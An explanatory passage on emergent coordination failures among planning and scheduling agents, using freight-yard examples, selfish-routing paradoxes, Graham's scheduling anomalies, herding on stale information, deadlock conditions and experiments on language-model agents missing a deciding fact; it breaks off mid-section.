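# Emergent behaviour among planning and scheduling agents, and the system-wide information needed to foresee incidents

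## Agents that plan separately in a shared system

Planning means choosing actions that lead to a goal, and scheduling means assigning times and resources, such as machines or vehicles, to those actions. For example, a dispatcher plans by deciding to send a container by rail, then schedules by putting it on the 14:10 train. Programs now do much of both, and often many run at once, each on its own task. An *agent* here is any program that chooses its own actions towards a goal, from a controller that follows fixed rules to a language model that can operate other software. Examples in *Adaptive Accountability in Networked MAS* (2025) include smart-grid scheduling, traffic control, supply chains and resource sharing between hospitals.

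Planning is hard even for one agent. In *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026), the computer scientist Joseph Sifakis describes it as a search through a tree in which the agent's possible actions alternate with events it does not control. The number of situations in the tree grows exponentially with how far ahead the agent looks. The events it does not control include the actions of other agents.

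A *coordinator*, a single agent or program that receives every agent's requests and plans for all of them, would remove some of that uncertainty. Sifakis considers this impractical for large systems because one planner cannot keep up with the number of agents, its failure stops everything, and messages to and from it take time. Even an owner who controls every agent may prefer several agents to one. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) gives three reasons: parts of a task may have to happen separately and simultaneously, the whole task may be too complex for one agent, and the other agents can carry on if one fails. The paper also lists privacy among the limits on how much agents can tell each other.

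Shared systems often have no single owner. Kopetz (2013), in *System-of-Systems Complexity*, describes large systems that grow when organisations connect what they already have. Nobody can force the parts to serve the whole, though incentives can influence them. Each organisation changes its own part when it needs to, with little thought for the rest, so a combination that works correctly today may not work correctly tomorrow.

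The drawback of dividing the work is that each agent decides from a *local view*, the part of the system's state that it can see at that moment. The *global state* is the state of the whole system at one moment, including other agents' commitments and messages still in transit. Most planning agents practise *local optimisation*, which means choosing the best plan for their own task given their local view.

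### A crane and two trucks

An imaginary freight yard has one crane and a shared calendar for booking it. At 8:40 agent A, which has a lorry of steel to unload, reads the calendar and finds 9:00 free. At 8:41 agent B, which has a lorry of timber, finds the same slot free because A has not yet written its booking. A writes its booking at 8:42 and B at 8:43, and the calendar software accepts both. Both lorries arrive at the crane at 9:00, and the timber waits an hour and misses its delivery deadline.

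That afternoon, agents C and D each have ten pallets to send to the same nearby town and a truck that holds twenty. Each agent finds that its truck is available, the €200 cost is acceptable and a two o'clock departure is early enough, so both trucks leave at two, half full. One truck could have carried all twenty pallets and saved €200.

No agent made a mistake, given what it could see. A and B each booked a slot that the calendar showed as free, and C and D each met a deadline at the lowest cost open to them. Both cases are still *coordination failures*, meaning that the combined result was worse than the same agents could have reached by fitting their plans together. The crane case is an *adverse incident*, a coordination failure that does harm, such as an outage, a deadlock, a collision or a missed deadline. The truck case is a *missed opportunity*, in which a better joint plan was available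 but no agent could see it or had reason to propose it.

The crane problem is also easier to notice, because a driver will complain about it. Nobody will complain about the trucks, since both deliveries arrived on time and every record shows a success. Someone would have to compare the two plans to find the lost €200, and nobody was responsible for doing that.

The calendar software is part of the *runtime*, the software around the agents that gives them their inputs and can carry out or reject their actions. B made its booking using *stale information*, a reading that was true when B took it but no longer true when B used it. The runtime could have checked the slot again at 8:43 and rejected the booking. A *commit check* is a test, made at the moment of acting, that an action is still valid in the current shared state. With a commit check, B would probably have taken the ten o'clock slot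 and warned the customer. The check would not have prevented the problem with the trucks, because their bookings were valid throughout.

### What makes behaviour emergent

*Emergent behaviour* is behaviour of the whole system that arises from interaction among its agents and that no agent shows alone. According to Kopetz, emergent properties can be beneficial or detrimental, and expected or unforeseen.

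*Emergent (mis)behavior vs. complex software systems* (Mogul, 2006) is about harmful emergent behaviour in computing. Mogul observed that people often cannot easily predict how a complex system will behave from the behaviour of its components, and expected this to happen more with software as it grew larger and more interconnected. He called for research into the causes of such misbehaviour and for tools to anticipate, detect and diagnose it. His cases ranged from network protocols to London's Millennium Footbridge, where people matched their steps to the sway of the deck and made it worse. In the SRI International slides *On Emergent Misbehavior*, Rushby notes that most of Mogul's cases come from operating systems and networks and involve lost performance or fairness more than outright failure. One of these cases is router synchronisation, in which routers that each send routine messages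 on their own timers gradually begin sending them at the same time.

For a definition precise enough to apply to the yard, the better source is Altmann, Schönberger and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence in Multi-Agent Systems*. They start from a true specification of what the whole system should do, written F\*. A specification here is a test that behaviour passes or fails. Agents usually cannot work from F\* directly. They may lack the information, and people can simulate the outcome of joint actions but cannot work backwards from a desired outcome to the right action for each agent. So a designer writes a local specification for each of the N agents, F₁ to F_N, and relies on the combination

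F₁ ∧ F₂ ∧ … ∧ F_N

(where ∧ means "and") as a stand-in for F\*. Emergence is behaviour that passes the combined local tests but fails F\*.

In the yard, A's local test checks that the steel has a slot the calendar showed as free, B's checks the same for the timber, and both pass. F\* also requires that the crane do one job at a time. This is a condition on pairs of bookings, and each local test checks only one booking. For the trucks, F\* would have to include something like "no more trips than the load requires".

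Altmann and colleagues distinguish this gap from a second one, in which an agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions, meets its local specification only most of the time. If A had booked a slot that the calendar showed as taken, A would have been faulty. Testing A alone could have revealed that fault, but it cannot reveal the double booking. The group also reproduced emergent gaps in two small simulated worlds.

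The definition depends heavily on F\*, the global specification, and the paper that proposes it acknowledges that in practice nobody may know F\* accurately. This matters most for missed opportunities. If the yard's owner never thought of sharing trucks, the system also satisfies F\* as written, so by the definition nothing went wrong. Rushby calls these unanticipated requirements and suggests they are easy to overlook because stating them may require terms that describe the whole system. For example, "collision" belongs in the safety goal of a self-driving car but has no meaning for its brakes.

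Some writers suspect that "emergent" just means "not foreseen". Rushby asks, "Emergent or just unexpected?", and answers that such behaviour is probably just unexpected, though the idea of emergence may still be a useful way to look at failures. Gomez (2009) makes the point more bluntly in *11/3 Reviews*, a set of graduate-seminar responses to Mogul's paper. Gomez argues that ants and drivers act without any view of the whole, but software generally has an architect who does have one, so an architect who fails to predict the result has just built a buggy system. Another member of the seminar, James Tavares, expected the category to shift over time as programmers learned to avoid old pitfalls.

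In *Emergence in Cyber-Physical Systems-of-Systems (CPSoSs)*, Kopetz, Bondavalli and colleagues call a phenomenon of the whole system emergent if it is of a new kind compared with anything the parts show in isolation. This definition does not depend on whether an observer is surprised. If "emergent" meant "not foreseen", a double booking would stop being emergent and become an ordinary bug once somebody had explained it.

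Their example is a seat-reservation program. Some of its processes lock the payment record and then the seat, while others lock the seat first. Either type runs flawlessly without the other. When both types run together, a process of one type may hold the payment record while a process of the other type holds the seat, so that each waits forever for the other, which is called deadlock. Computer scientists had fully explained deadlock by about 1970, but it is still emergent because a process running alone never halts in that way. The formal test in Altmann and colleagues, which compares F\* with the local tests, also does not require anyone to be surprised, although they cite a philosophical definition under which emergent properties are unpredictable.

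Gomez's complaint is partly right. Where one owner runs the whole yard, the double booking is emergent but also a design flaw, and the owner should have put a check in the calendar. The complaint is much weaker when several organisations supply the agents, because no architect then has the global view it assumes. Even careful pairwise testing can miss problems. Rushby points out that engineers may verify that components A and B together deliver one property and that A and C deliver another, then find that C disrupts what A and B do together. Rushby gives this as the reason the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies only complete aeroplanes and engines.

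### Four causes

How to repair an emergent failure depends on why the local plans did not fit together. Four causes call for different remedies, and the label "emergent" does not distinguish them.

*Missing information* explains what happened with the trucks, because nothing in C's local view revealed D's load. *Looking Forward* (Xing and Lin, 2025) makes the general point that coordination is fragile because no single agent has a view of the entire system. If C and D work for the same firm and both can read the day's loads, either could propose a shared trip.

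Now suppose that C and D work for rival carriers and that each carrier is paid per trip. Each agent has full details of the other's half-empty truck but still sends its own. The cause is *conflicting incentives*, so more data would not change the outcome, although a rule for splitting the saving might.

Suppose next that the yard's gate can pass twelve trucks an hour and that ten agents each plan two departures between two and three o'clock. Each agent may have this limit on file, but nobody has both the task of adding up the twenty departures and the authority to turn eight away. This is a *shared limit that nobody owns*, and better information won't be of much use until somebody takes charge of it.

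*Bad timing* explains the crane's double booking. The calendar was accurate at 8:40 and at 8:41, but the delay between reading it and writing to it caused the conflict. A more detailed calendar, read equally early, would not have prevented this. Earlier research cited by Kopetz and colleagues found that variable delays are a key cause of emergent misbehaviour. Such a delay contributed to the 2025 outage at Amazon Web Services, where one automated process overwrote a newer plan with an older one. Timing can also prolong a failure. *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (2026) deals with overloads that persist because components, each working correctly, keep feeding load back to one another. The remedy it proposes, like the remedy for deadlock, involves scheduling.

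Real cases mix these causes, and choosing a label can require judgement. A workable test is to ask which single change would have prevented the result.

Hammond and colleagues instead sort failures by the agents' goals. Miscoordination occurs when agents with the same goal fail to cooperate, and conflict occurs when agents with different goals fail to cooperate. Collusion occurs when agents cooperate in a setting, such as a market, where people want them to compete. Conflicting incentives belong under conflict, but missing information, a limit that no one is responsible for, or bad timing can also cause failures among agents that share the same goal.

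### What each kind of evidence can show

Theory can show that a bad result is possible, or unavoidable, in every system that meets certain assumptions. For example, any program in which processes take the same locks in opposite orders can deadlock. But a manager cannot learn from the theory how often the yard will jam, or whether the yard meets the assumptions.

In a simulation, a researcher can replay the same day with and without a shared calendar to isolate the calendar's effect. Simulation is also the most practical way to measure missed opportunities, since in a small enough world the researcher can compute the best joint plan and compare it with what the agents did. But the researcher also designs the simulated world, so the results may not carry over to real systems. Altmann and colleagues say their simulated worlds are relatively simple and may not capture the complexity of real applications,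 and Hammond and colleagues call for studies of how well simulations match real deployments.

Experiments with language-model agents run the actual decision-making software, usually on an invented task. In one experiment by Hammond and colleagues, two models had to make way for an emergency vehicle. Without special training, they failed in 2 of 40 runs. They failed in 31 of 40 after the researchers trained one on American rules, which require yielding to the right, and the other on Indian rules, which in the experiment required yielding to the left. Incompatible conventions are evidently enough to cause failure between agents that share a goal. Because the researchers created the conflict deliberately, the experiment does not measure how often such pairs would meet on a road. Short experiments also tend to miss slow failures. According to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026),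 emergent failures often need time to develop and spread, so evaluators should run all the agents together with their infrastructure, over many rounds and in conditions close to the eventual deployment.

Incident reports describe actual losses in real systems, and the good ones give the order of events to the minute. But they omit the days when the same agents ran without trouble, so they can't be used to calculate a failure rate. The organisation that suffered the failure often writes the report and decides how much to disclose. Someone might write a report about the crane if the late timber cost enough, but nobody would ever write one about the trucks.

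Execution logs also cover uneventful days, so analysts can use them to calculate rates. But a log contains only what somebody chose to record, often just one agent's inputs and actions. To find the two half-full trucks, an analyst needs both agents' logs, recorded with synchronized clocks. Kopetz recommends a common time base across all the connected systems so that people can establish the order of events. Surveys of practitioners can reveal losses that no log contains, but they rely on what people noticed and how they explained it.

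## Why good local plans can add up to a bad result

Economists, mathematicians and computer scientists have worked out many coordination failures among competent agents in examples small enough to solve by hand.

### Pigou's two roads and the price of anarchy

According to *When is selfish routing bad?* (2017), the economist Arthur Pigou was probably the first to notice that drivers who each choose their own fastest route can waste time overall, in 1920. In the modern version of Pigou's example, two roads connect two towns. The long road always takes 60 minutes. The short road takes 60x minutes, where x is the fraction of drivers who use it, so it takes 30 minutes with half the drivers on it and 60 with all of them.

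The short road is never slower than the long one, so every driver takes it and every trip lasts 60 minutes. This is an *equilibrium*, a state in which no driver can save time by switching roads if the others don't.

Now suppose that somebody could assign drivers to roads. The average trip would take

x · 60x + (1 − x) · 60 = 60(x² − x + 1) minutes.

The slope of this expression is 60(2x − 1), which is zero at x = ½, where the average is 45 minutes. Half the drivers take 30 minutes and half take 60. Nobody is worse off than before, but the arrangement will not last without enforcement, because any driver on the long road can save time by switching to the short one.

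The *price of anarchy* is the total cost of the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest possible total cost. Here it is 60/45, or 4/3. A value of 1 would mean that letting agents choose separately does not increase the total cost. Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou proposed the ratio in 1999, and Papadimitriou named it in 2001, according to *The Price of Anarchy in Routing Games* (2019).

The cause in Pigou's example is conflicting incentives. Every driver can know both roads perfectly and still ignore the delay their car causes the others. On the short road, that delay adds up to another 60x minutes. If a road authority charged each driver the money value of 60x minutes, the short road would in effect count as 120x minutes, and drivers would use it only until 120x = 60. Half of them would then be on the short road, which is the best split. The authority would need control of the road before it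 could charge anyone, so the example also partly involves the shared limit that nobody owns.

An authority that cannot charge tolls can reduce total travel time by deliberately slowing a road. *Improving the Price of Anarchy for Selfish Routing via Coordination Mechanisms* (2012) proves that this can work even when the added delay counts towards the total. For two parallel roads whose travel times rise linearly with traffic, the added delay lowers the worst-case ratio of total travel time under selfish routing to the best achievable total from 4/3 to about 1.19. In Pigou's network, it removes the inefficiency entirely. The authority could, for example, hold cars on the short road for an hour whenever more than half the drivers choose it. Half the drivers would then take that road, and no cars would be held.

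Roughgarden and Tardos proved in 2002 that the ratio never exceeds 4/3 in a network of any size, if travel time on every road is a straight-line function of traffic. *Resource Augmentation* (2020) explains that this limit fails when congestion sets in more sharply. If the short road takes 60x¹⁰ minutes, all the drivers still use it and still take 60 minutes. But a planner who kept about 21% of them off it would cut the average to 17 minutes, for a ratio of about 3.5. Higher powers increase the ratio without limit. Queues for a nearly full computer also tend to grow sharply, so it isn't safe to assume the 4/3 limit holds for software.

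The limit of 4/3 also assumes that each driver is a negligible part of the traffic. *A real world network pricing game with less severe Braess' Paradox* (2009) gives a limit of (3 + √5)/2, or about 2.62, when single users control sizeable shares of the traffic, as an agent dispatching a whole fleet would. Both limits are worst cases. *When is selfish routing bad?* cites an estimate of 1.11 to 1.22 for Singapore, which is an upper limit on the city's true ratio.

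### Braess's paradox

In 1968 the mathematician Dietrich Braess found a network in which a new road makes every trip longer. Two routes lead from a suburb to a city. The northern route crosses a narrow bridge and then follows a motorway, while the southern route follows a motorway and then crosses a narrow bridge. Each motorway takes 60 minutes regardless of traffic, and each bridge takes 60x minutes, where x is the fraction of drivers who cross it. The drivers split evenly, so each trip takes 30 + 60 = 90 minutes.

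The city then builds a link, so short that driving it takes no time, from the far end of the northern bridge to the near end of the southern one. A driver can now cross both bridges and avoid both motorways. A bridge never takes longer than the 60 minutes a motorway takes, so this route is never slower than the old ones, and everyone switches to it. Both bridges then carry all the traffic, and the trip takes 60 + 0 + 60 = 120 minutes. A driver who goes back to an old route still spends 60 minutes on the bridge and 60 on the motorway, which is also 120 minutes.

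The best possible average is still 90 minutes, when nobody uses the new link, so the price of anarchy is again 4/3, up from 1 before the city built the link. Closing the link would save everyone half an hour, but no driver can achieve this alone. The cause is again conflicting incentives, but this time an improvement to the system exposed the conflict.

Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2016), in *Informational Braess' Paradox*, note that the same reasoning applies to any network whose users compete for congested resources, including communication networks. They add that traffic engineers often restrict drivers' choices for this reason, for instance by metering the cars that enter a motorway. The calculation assumes that drivers settle into the equilibrium, but Bittihn and Schadschneider (2020), in *The Effect of Modern Traffic Information on Braess' Paradox*, raise the possibility that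 drivers who rely on navigation apps and past experience never reach it.

### Graham's scheduling anomalies

Extra capacity can also slow down agents that have no conflict. In *Bounds for Certain Multiprocessing Anomalies*, Graham (1966) studied identical processors that work through one shared list of tasks, some of which cannot start until others have finished. Under a rule known as *list scheduling*, a processor that becomes free takes the first task on the list that is ready and works on it without a break. The rule seems sensible because a processor waits only when no task is ready.

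Graham showed in 1966 that adding a processor, shortening the tasks and removing some of the requirements to wait can each make the work finish later, although a manager would expect none of these changes to delay it. He returned to the subject in *Bounds on Multiprocessing Timing Anomalies* (1969).

The usual example has nine tasks, which in list order take 3, 2, 2, 2, 4, 4, 4, 4 and 9 hours. Task 9 must wait for task 1, and tasks 5 to 8 must wait for task 4.

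With three processors, tasks 1, 2 and 3 start immediately. Task 4 starts at hour 2, and the other free processor sits idle because no other task is ready. At hour 3 task 1 ends. Tasks 5 to 8 are still waiting for task 4, so a free processor skips them and starts task 9, which runs until hour 12. The other two processors do tasks 5 to 8 in pairs and also finish at hour 12. No schedule could be faster, because tasks 1 and 9 must run one after the other and together take twelve hours.

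A fourth processor lets task 4 start at once and end at hour 2. Three processors then begin tasks 5, 6 and 7. When task 1 ends at hour 3, tasks 8 and 9 are both ready, and the free processor takes task 8 because it comes first on the list. Task 9 cannot start until hour 6, and the work ends at hour 15.

| Change to the three-processor case | Task 9 starts | All work ends |
|---|---|---|
| None | hour 3 | hour 12 |
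| Add a fourth processor | hour 6 | hour 15 |
| Shorten every task by one hour | hour 5 | hour 13 |
| Let tasks 5 and 6 start without waiting for task 4 | hour 7 | hour 16 |

Each improvement makes four-hour tasks available earlier, and they then occupy the processors when the nine-hour task should be starting.

Graham also proved a limit on the damage. With m processors, list scheduling never takes more than 2 − 1/m times as long as the best schedule. To see why, call the best possible time B. The tasks contain at most mB processor-hours of work, since m processors can finish them in B hours. The rest of the schedule is idle time. Graham's main step was to find a chain of tasks, each of which must wait for the one before, such that whenever any processor is idle, another one is working on the chain. Even the best schedule has to run the chain in sequence, so the chain takes at most B hours.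 While it runs, at most m − 1 processors are idle, which gives at most (m − 1)B idle hours. Spreading the work and the idle time over m processors gives

finishing time ≤ [mB + (m − 1)B] / m = (2 − 1/m)B.

The limit is 1.5 for two processors and approaches 2 as the number of processors grows. A similar argument covers a change from n processors to n′. The new schedule takes at most 1 + (n − 1)/n′ times as long as the old one. Going from three processors to four therefore allows a ratio of up to 1.5, and the nine-task example reaches 1.25. Graham had only early simulation results on how often this matters, and they suggested that ratios of 1.1 or more were quite common.

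The nine-task example is a case of missing information, because using more information would have prevented the bad result. A processor that follows the list ignores how long a task is and what depends on it. If each free processor instead took the ready task at the head of the longest chain of unfinished work, then with four processors task 9 would start at hour 3 and everything would end at hour 12. But that rule does not always find the best schedule. Graham gives its worst-case ratio to the shortest possible finishing time as 2 − 2/(m + 1), where m is the number of processors. For three processors this is 1.5, compared with 1.67 for following an arbitrary list. An agent can have all the relevant facts and still lose time by deciding one task at a time, and searching for the best complete schedule usually takes much more computation.

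### Herding on old information

In 1988 Bernardo Huberman and Tad Hogg published a model of computer networks without a central scheduler, which they called computational ecologies. According to *Learning in Multi-level Stochastic games with Delayed Information* (2013), many agents in the model choose between resources using old information about what the other agents prefer.

Youssefmir and Huberman, in *Clustered Volatility in Multiagent Dynamics*, give the equation for two resources:

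df/dt = −α(f − ρ)

Here f is the fraction of agents now using resource 1, α is the rate at which agents reconsider, and ρ is the probability that an agent who reconsiders will pick resource 1. If crowding makes a resource less useful, ρ falls as f rises. With current and exact information, f settles at the value where both resources are equally useful. If the information is delayed, ρ depends on an earlier value of f. Agents keep moving to resource 1 after it has filled up, because their information still shows it as empty, and later they keep leaving after it has emptied. As a result, f can oscillate steadily or vary chaotically, and everyone does worse.

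In a small example, a hundred jobs arrive each minute, evenly spaced, and two machines can each do fifty a minute. A board shows how many jobs are waiting at each machine, but it is updated only once a minute. At the start, no jobs are waiting at the left machine and ten are waiting at the right one. Every arriving job goes to the machine with the shorter queue on the board.

| Minute | Left queue | Right queue | Total, all to the shorter queue | Total, even split |
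|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 50 | 0 | 50 | 10 |
| 2 | 0 | 50 | 50 | 10 |
| 3 | 50 | 0 | 50 | 10 |

In the first minute, all hundred jobs go to the left machine, which finishes fifty and leaves fifty waiting. The right machine clears its ten jobs in twelve seconds and then sits idle for long enough to have done forty more. The system has no spare capacity to catch up, so the backlog stays at fifty from then on and switches machines every minute. A job waits 30 seconds on average.

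If the jobs ignore the board and split evenly, each machine receives fifty a minute and finishes fifty, so the backlog stays at ten and the average wait is 6 seconds. Refreshing the board every twelve seconds or faster would also keep the total at ten, because the machine that the jobs were avoiding would never run out of work before the next refresh. The problem was bad timing, since the board was accurate at each update and nobody gained from the crowding.

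Mitzenmacher, in *How Useful is Old Information?*, studied the same problem with jobs that arrive at random and take random times. In the main simulations, which had a hundred servers running at 90% of capacity, joining the shortest queue was the best strategy if the board was always current, but did worse than picking a server at random with even a short interval between updates. Mitzenmacher calls this "herd behavior" and compares it to the rush when a supermarket announces that another checkout has opened. Herd behavior has occurred in at least one working system, TranSend, whose developers saw queue lengths swing rapidly because load information arrived only periodically.

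Jobs waited less when each one used only some of the queue lengths on the board. If each job looked up two servers at random and joined the one with the shorter listed queue, waiting times stayed low across a wide range of update intervals. Two servers even worked better than three over much of that range. The random choice spreads out jobs that arrive together, while the comparison still steers them away from the longest queues. When updates were very rare, choosing a server purely at random worked best.

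Mitzenmacher also tested another fix, in which every arriving job adds itself to the board immediately, but finished jobs stay on it until the next update. On a system with many servers and slow updates, this performed substantially better than the two-server rule. The developers of TranSend stopped their system's swings in essentially the same way. However, every job has to read and write one central board. In the freight yard's crane example, the equivalent would be a calendar that showed A's booking as soon as A chose the slot.

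The jobs also herded much less when the age of their information varied from job to job, even though the average age was the same. Jobs that arrived at nearly the same moment then had different information about the queues and made different choices. Youssefmir and Huberman describe a related effect in a model where agents could switch among a hundred strategies that used information of different ages, and copied whichever strategies were performing best. Chaotic swings settled into a stable balance, but in simulations with 5,000 agents, the balance occasionally broke down in sudden bursts of instability. Many mixtures of strategies are stable, but as agents keep switching, the mixture occasionally drifts to an unstable one. Faster switching ended each burst sooner but also made bursts more frequent.

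More frequent messages can give agents fresher information, but messages take time to travel and effort to process, which is one of several limits on what agents can know. Giving all agents the same goal does not remove the problem either. Hogg (1995), in *Social Dilemmas in Computational Ecosystems*, shows that agents built for a single overall purpose can contribute too little to something that benefits them all, and that limited information can cause this just as conflicting incentives can.

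### The four conditions for deadlock

Herding wastes capacity, but a deadlock, like the one in the seat-reservation program, stops work altogether. In the freight yard, agent A might hold the crane and ask for the loading dock while agent B holds the dock and asks for the crane. Coffman, Elphick and Shoshani, in *System Deadlocks*, set out four conditions that must all hold for this to happen:

1. *Mutual exclusion.* Only one agent at a time can use the crane, and the same goes for the dock.
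2. *Wait for.* Each agent keeps what it has while it waits for more.
3. *No preemption.* Nobody can take the crane or the dock away from an agent before it has finished.
4. *Circular wait.* A is waiting for B, and B is waiting for A. In larger cases the circle has more members.

Preventing any one of these conditions prevents the deadlock. The yard can hardly avoid mutual exclusion, since two lorries cannot use one crane at the same time. But it could require each agent to request the crane and the dock in a single step and start only when it has both, though this would leave equipment reserved and unused. It could require an agent whose request fails to release what it holds and try again, which works well only if a half-finished job is easy to pause. Or it could require every agent to take the crane before the dock. B would then have to get the crane first, so no circle of waiting agents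 could form.

Deadlock is another case of bad timing. The same two plans would have worked if A had finished before B began. A deadlock also becomes inevitable before anything looks wrong. Once A holds the crane and B holds the dock, both may keep working normally for a while, but they are bound to get stuck if each still needs the other's equipment and neither can give up its own. Somebody who knew in advance what each agent would need could refuse B the dock in time to prevent this. Coffman and colleagues discuss such methods for systems whose jobs can declare their needs beforehand.

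Without such declarations, a system can still detect a deadlock after it has formed. Its software draws an arrow from each resource an agent holds to each one that agent is requesting. If there is only one of each resource, a closed loop of arrows means deadlock. With several identical cranes, a loop doesn't prove deadlock, so the software looks for an agent whose outstanding requests the free resources could satisfy. It assumes that this agent finishes and returns everything it holds, then repeats the search with the larger supply until it finds no more such agents. Any agents left are deadlocked. Both methods require the holdings and requests of every agent. From its own records, A can tell only that the dock is busy, which is normal in a working yard.

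### When more information makes things worse

Giving agents more information can make the overall result worse when many of them react to it and to one another, even though it can't hurt a competent planner acting alone, which can ignore it.

Acemoglu and colleagues asked whether drivers can lose by learning about a road. In their model, each group of drivers knows only some of the roads, and each driver takes the fastest route they know. An *informational Braess paradox* occurs if one group learns of more roads, the other groups' knowledge stays the same, and the group that learned ends up with longer trips.

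One example has five roads. Two go from the origin to a halfway town, two go from that town to the destination, and a bypass goes directly from the origin to the destination. The cost of each road depends on its traffic, x.

| Road | Connects | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | origin to halfway town | x/2 |
| 2 | origin to halfway town | x + 3/4 |
| 3 | halfway town to destination | 4x/3 |
| 4 | halfway town to destination | 2 |
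| 5 | bypass | x |

Group 1 has 3.25 units of traffic and knows roads 2, 3 and 5. Group 2 has 1 unit and knows roads 1, 4 and 5. In equilibrium, every driver has a travel time of 2.5. All of group 2 takes roads 1 and 4, which take 0.5 and 2. In group 1, 0.75 units take roads 2 and 3, which take 1.5 and 1, and the other 2.5 units take road 5, the bypass.

Then group 1 learns about road 1. A single driver who combined it with road 3 would have a travel time of only 1.5, so group 1 drivers start using it. Traffic on road 1 builds until group 2 finds it too slow and moves to the bypass. In the new equilibrium, 1.5 units of group 1 take roads 1 and 3, with a travel time of 0.75 + 2 = 2.75. Everyone else takes the bypass, which carries 2.75 units and has a travel time of 2.75. Both groups are worse off, including group 1, which received the information.

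Telling both groups about all five roads would leave the travel time at 2.75. But a coordinator with the same complete map could keep everyone at 2.5 by sending traffic along the old routes. The paradox is therefore a case of conflicting incentives, like Pigou's roads, and the information made the conflict worse.

Acemoglu and colleagues also identified which networks avoid the paradox. A network is linearly independent if every route through it includes at least one road that no other route uses. If a network consists of one or more linearly independent networks joined end to end, no group can lose by learning about more roads, whatever the travel times. In every other network, some combination of travel times and knowledge of the roads produces the paradox. Acemoglu and colleagues expect few real networks to meet the condition, so they consider the paradox hard to rule out in practice.

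A weaker condition is enough when everyone except one group already knows every road and that last group learns all the roads it was missing. The group cannot lose on any network in which no two routes use the same road in opposite directions. The five-road network meets this condition, but the harm in the example came from telling group 1 about one road while both groups still had gaps in their knowledge. Acemoglu and colleagues also proved that unequal knowledge does not raise the worst-case price of anarchy above its level when all drivers know every road.

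## What agents can and cannot know from partial views

Extra information can hurt drivers who compete for the same roads. But even agents that share a goal need a minimum amount of information to act correctly, and that amount depends on which situations they have to tell apart.

### Situations that look the same

Suppose an agent in the freight yard must load a container onto either the northbound or the southbound train. The sales office knows the destination, but the agent's screen shows only that the container is ready. Any rule that uses only the screen will choose the same train whether the container should go north or south, so it will be wrong in one of those cases.

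The *observation-aliasing theorem* in *Global Coherence* (Heng, 2026) gives the exact condition under which an agent can always act validly from what it sees. Whether an action is valid in a situation can depend on anything that matters, such as a budget, a safety rule or the agent's authority. A *policy* is a rule that picks one action for each view, meaning what the agent sees of a situation. A policy that always picks a valid action exists if and only if, for every view, all the situations that produce that view share at least one valid action.

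The proof has two halves:

1. Suppose a policy always acts validly, and take any view y. The policy picks the same action, π(y), in every situation that produces y. Since that action is valid in all of them, they share a valid action.
2. Now suppose that the situations behind each view share a valid action. Pick one such action for each view, and let the policy use it whenever the agent has that view. The policy then always acts validly.

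No action is valid in both container situations, so no policy is safe. If the agent may also hold the container in the yard, holding is valid in both, and always holding is a safe policy. But the container then never leaves, so a policy can guarantee valid actions without guaranteeing progress.

The theorem also covers missed opportunities, because it still holds if "valid" means "within a chosen margin of the best result". In the earlier truck example, agent C sees the same information whether D has ten pallets or twenty. If D has ten, C should put its own ten pallets on D's truck and save €200. If D has twenty, D's truck is full and C must send its own truck. No single choice is good enough in both cases, so C cannot reliably avoid the waste unless it learns about D's load.

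Choosing at random helps only a little. Suppose k situations look the same to an agent and no action is valid in more than one of them. The agent must then pick each action with the same probability in all k situations. Its chances of success in the k situations therefore add up to at most 1, so at least one of them is no higher than 1/k. The agent can achieve 1/k in every situation by taking one valid action for each and picking evenly among them. A partial hint may not help much either. With four such situations and one yes-or-no hint, the agent can guarantee at most a 1/2 chance of success in every situation. It needs two such hints to be sure of choosing a valid action.

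These limits apply to guarantees. If 95% of containers go north, an agent that sends them all north is right 95% of the time, which may be acceptable if mistakes do little harm. Heng acknowledges that the underlying idea is old, with precedents in robot learning and distributed computing. A designer can use the theorem to test whether an agent needs a better view or better reasoning.

### What agents gain by talking

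The loading agent can solve its problem by asking the sales office, but it gains nothing by asking two other loading agents that have the same screen. In general, agents that only exchange messages cannot learn anything beyond what their combined views contain.

Suppose each agent's view is the same in two different situations. The first messages depend only on those views, so they are the same in both. Each later message depends only on its sender's view and the earlier messages, so it is the same too. The team must therefore reach the same decision in both situations, however many reviewers or rounds of discussion it adds.

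Talking helps when the deciding facts are spread across the group. Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, define *distributed knowledge* as what someone would know if they knew everything that each member knows. The deadlock over the crane and the dock is an example, because only the two agents' combined records reveal it. Researchers use hidden-profile experiments, in which each member of a group starts with different facts, to test whether language-model agents pool such facts in practice.

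Heng tested the case in which nobody can see the deciding fact. Each of 40 tasks was a log of 60 events in which three teams made, reverted and reapplied changes to one shared setting. A language model, gpt-6-sol, had to name the version in force at the end. Each task had one form that showed the last event and one that hid it. That event could be any of three operations, each leaving a different version in force, so guessing would solve about 13 of the 40 hidden tasks.

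| Method | Last event visible | Last event hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Low, medium or high reasoning effort | 40 of 40 each | 12, 17 and 14 of 40 |
| A planner and a verifier | 40 of 40 | 13 of 40 |
| Majority vote of five answers | 40 of 40 | 13 of 39 |
| Search tool that cannot reveal the event | 40 of 40 | 13 of 40 |
| Search tool that can read the event | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 |
| One sentence naming the current version | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 |

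None of the methods that left the event hidden did significantly better than chance. This follows from the task design, because the model received identical text for all three possible answers. The perfect scores with the event visible are more informative because they show that the model could do the task. The model reported 35–45% confidence when the event was hidden, compared with 100% when it was visible.

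A companion study used 80 new tasks and two models from another company, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5. When given the current version, both models solved all 80 tasks. Without it, Opus solved 13 to 21 and Haiku solved 0 to 6, while random guessing would solve about 27. In 76 of the 80 tasks, Haiku's answer was the version in force before the hidden event, as if nothing had changed, which was always wrong in these tasks. An agent that lacks part of the information may therefore do worse than chance if it makes the same wrong assumption every time.

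Heng, the paper's only author, works at Tote AI, which makes an AI-based checkout system for fuel and convenience stores, according to CSP Daily News' *Tote.ai plans convenience-store tech expansion*. The experiments test Heng's own theory, although the tasks were fixed before scoring. The experiments do not measure how often agents in actual use lack a deciding fact.

### Plans that fit in pairs but not together

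A group of agents can have all the facts and still end up with an impossible plan. Suppose there are two shifts, morning and afternoon, and the steel crew must work the same shift as both the crane and the forklift. But the crane and the forklift share one operator, so they must work different shifts. No choice of shifts suits all three, even though each pair can find shifts that suit both.

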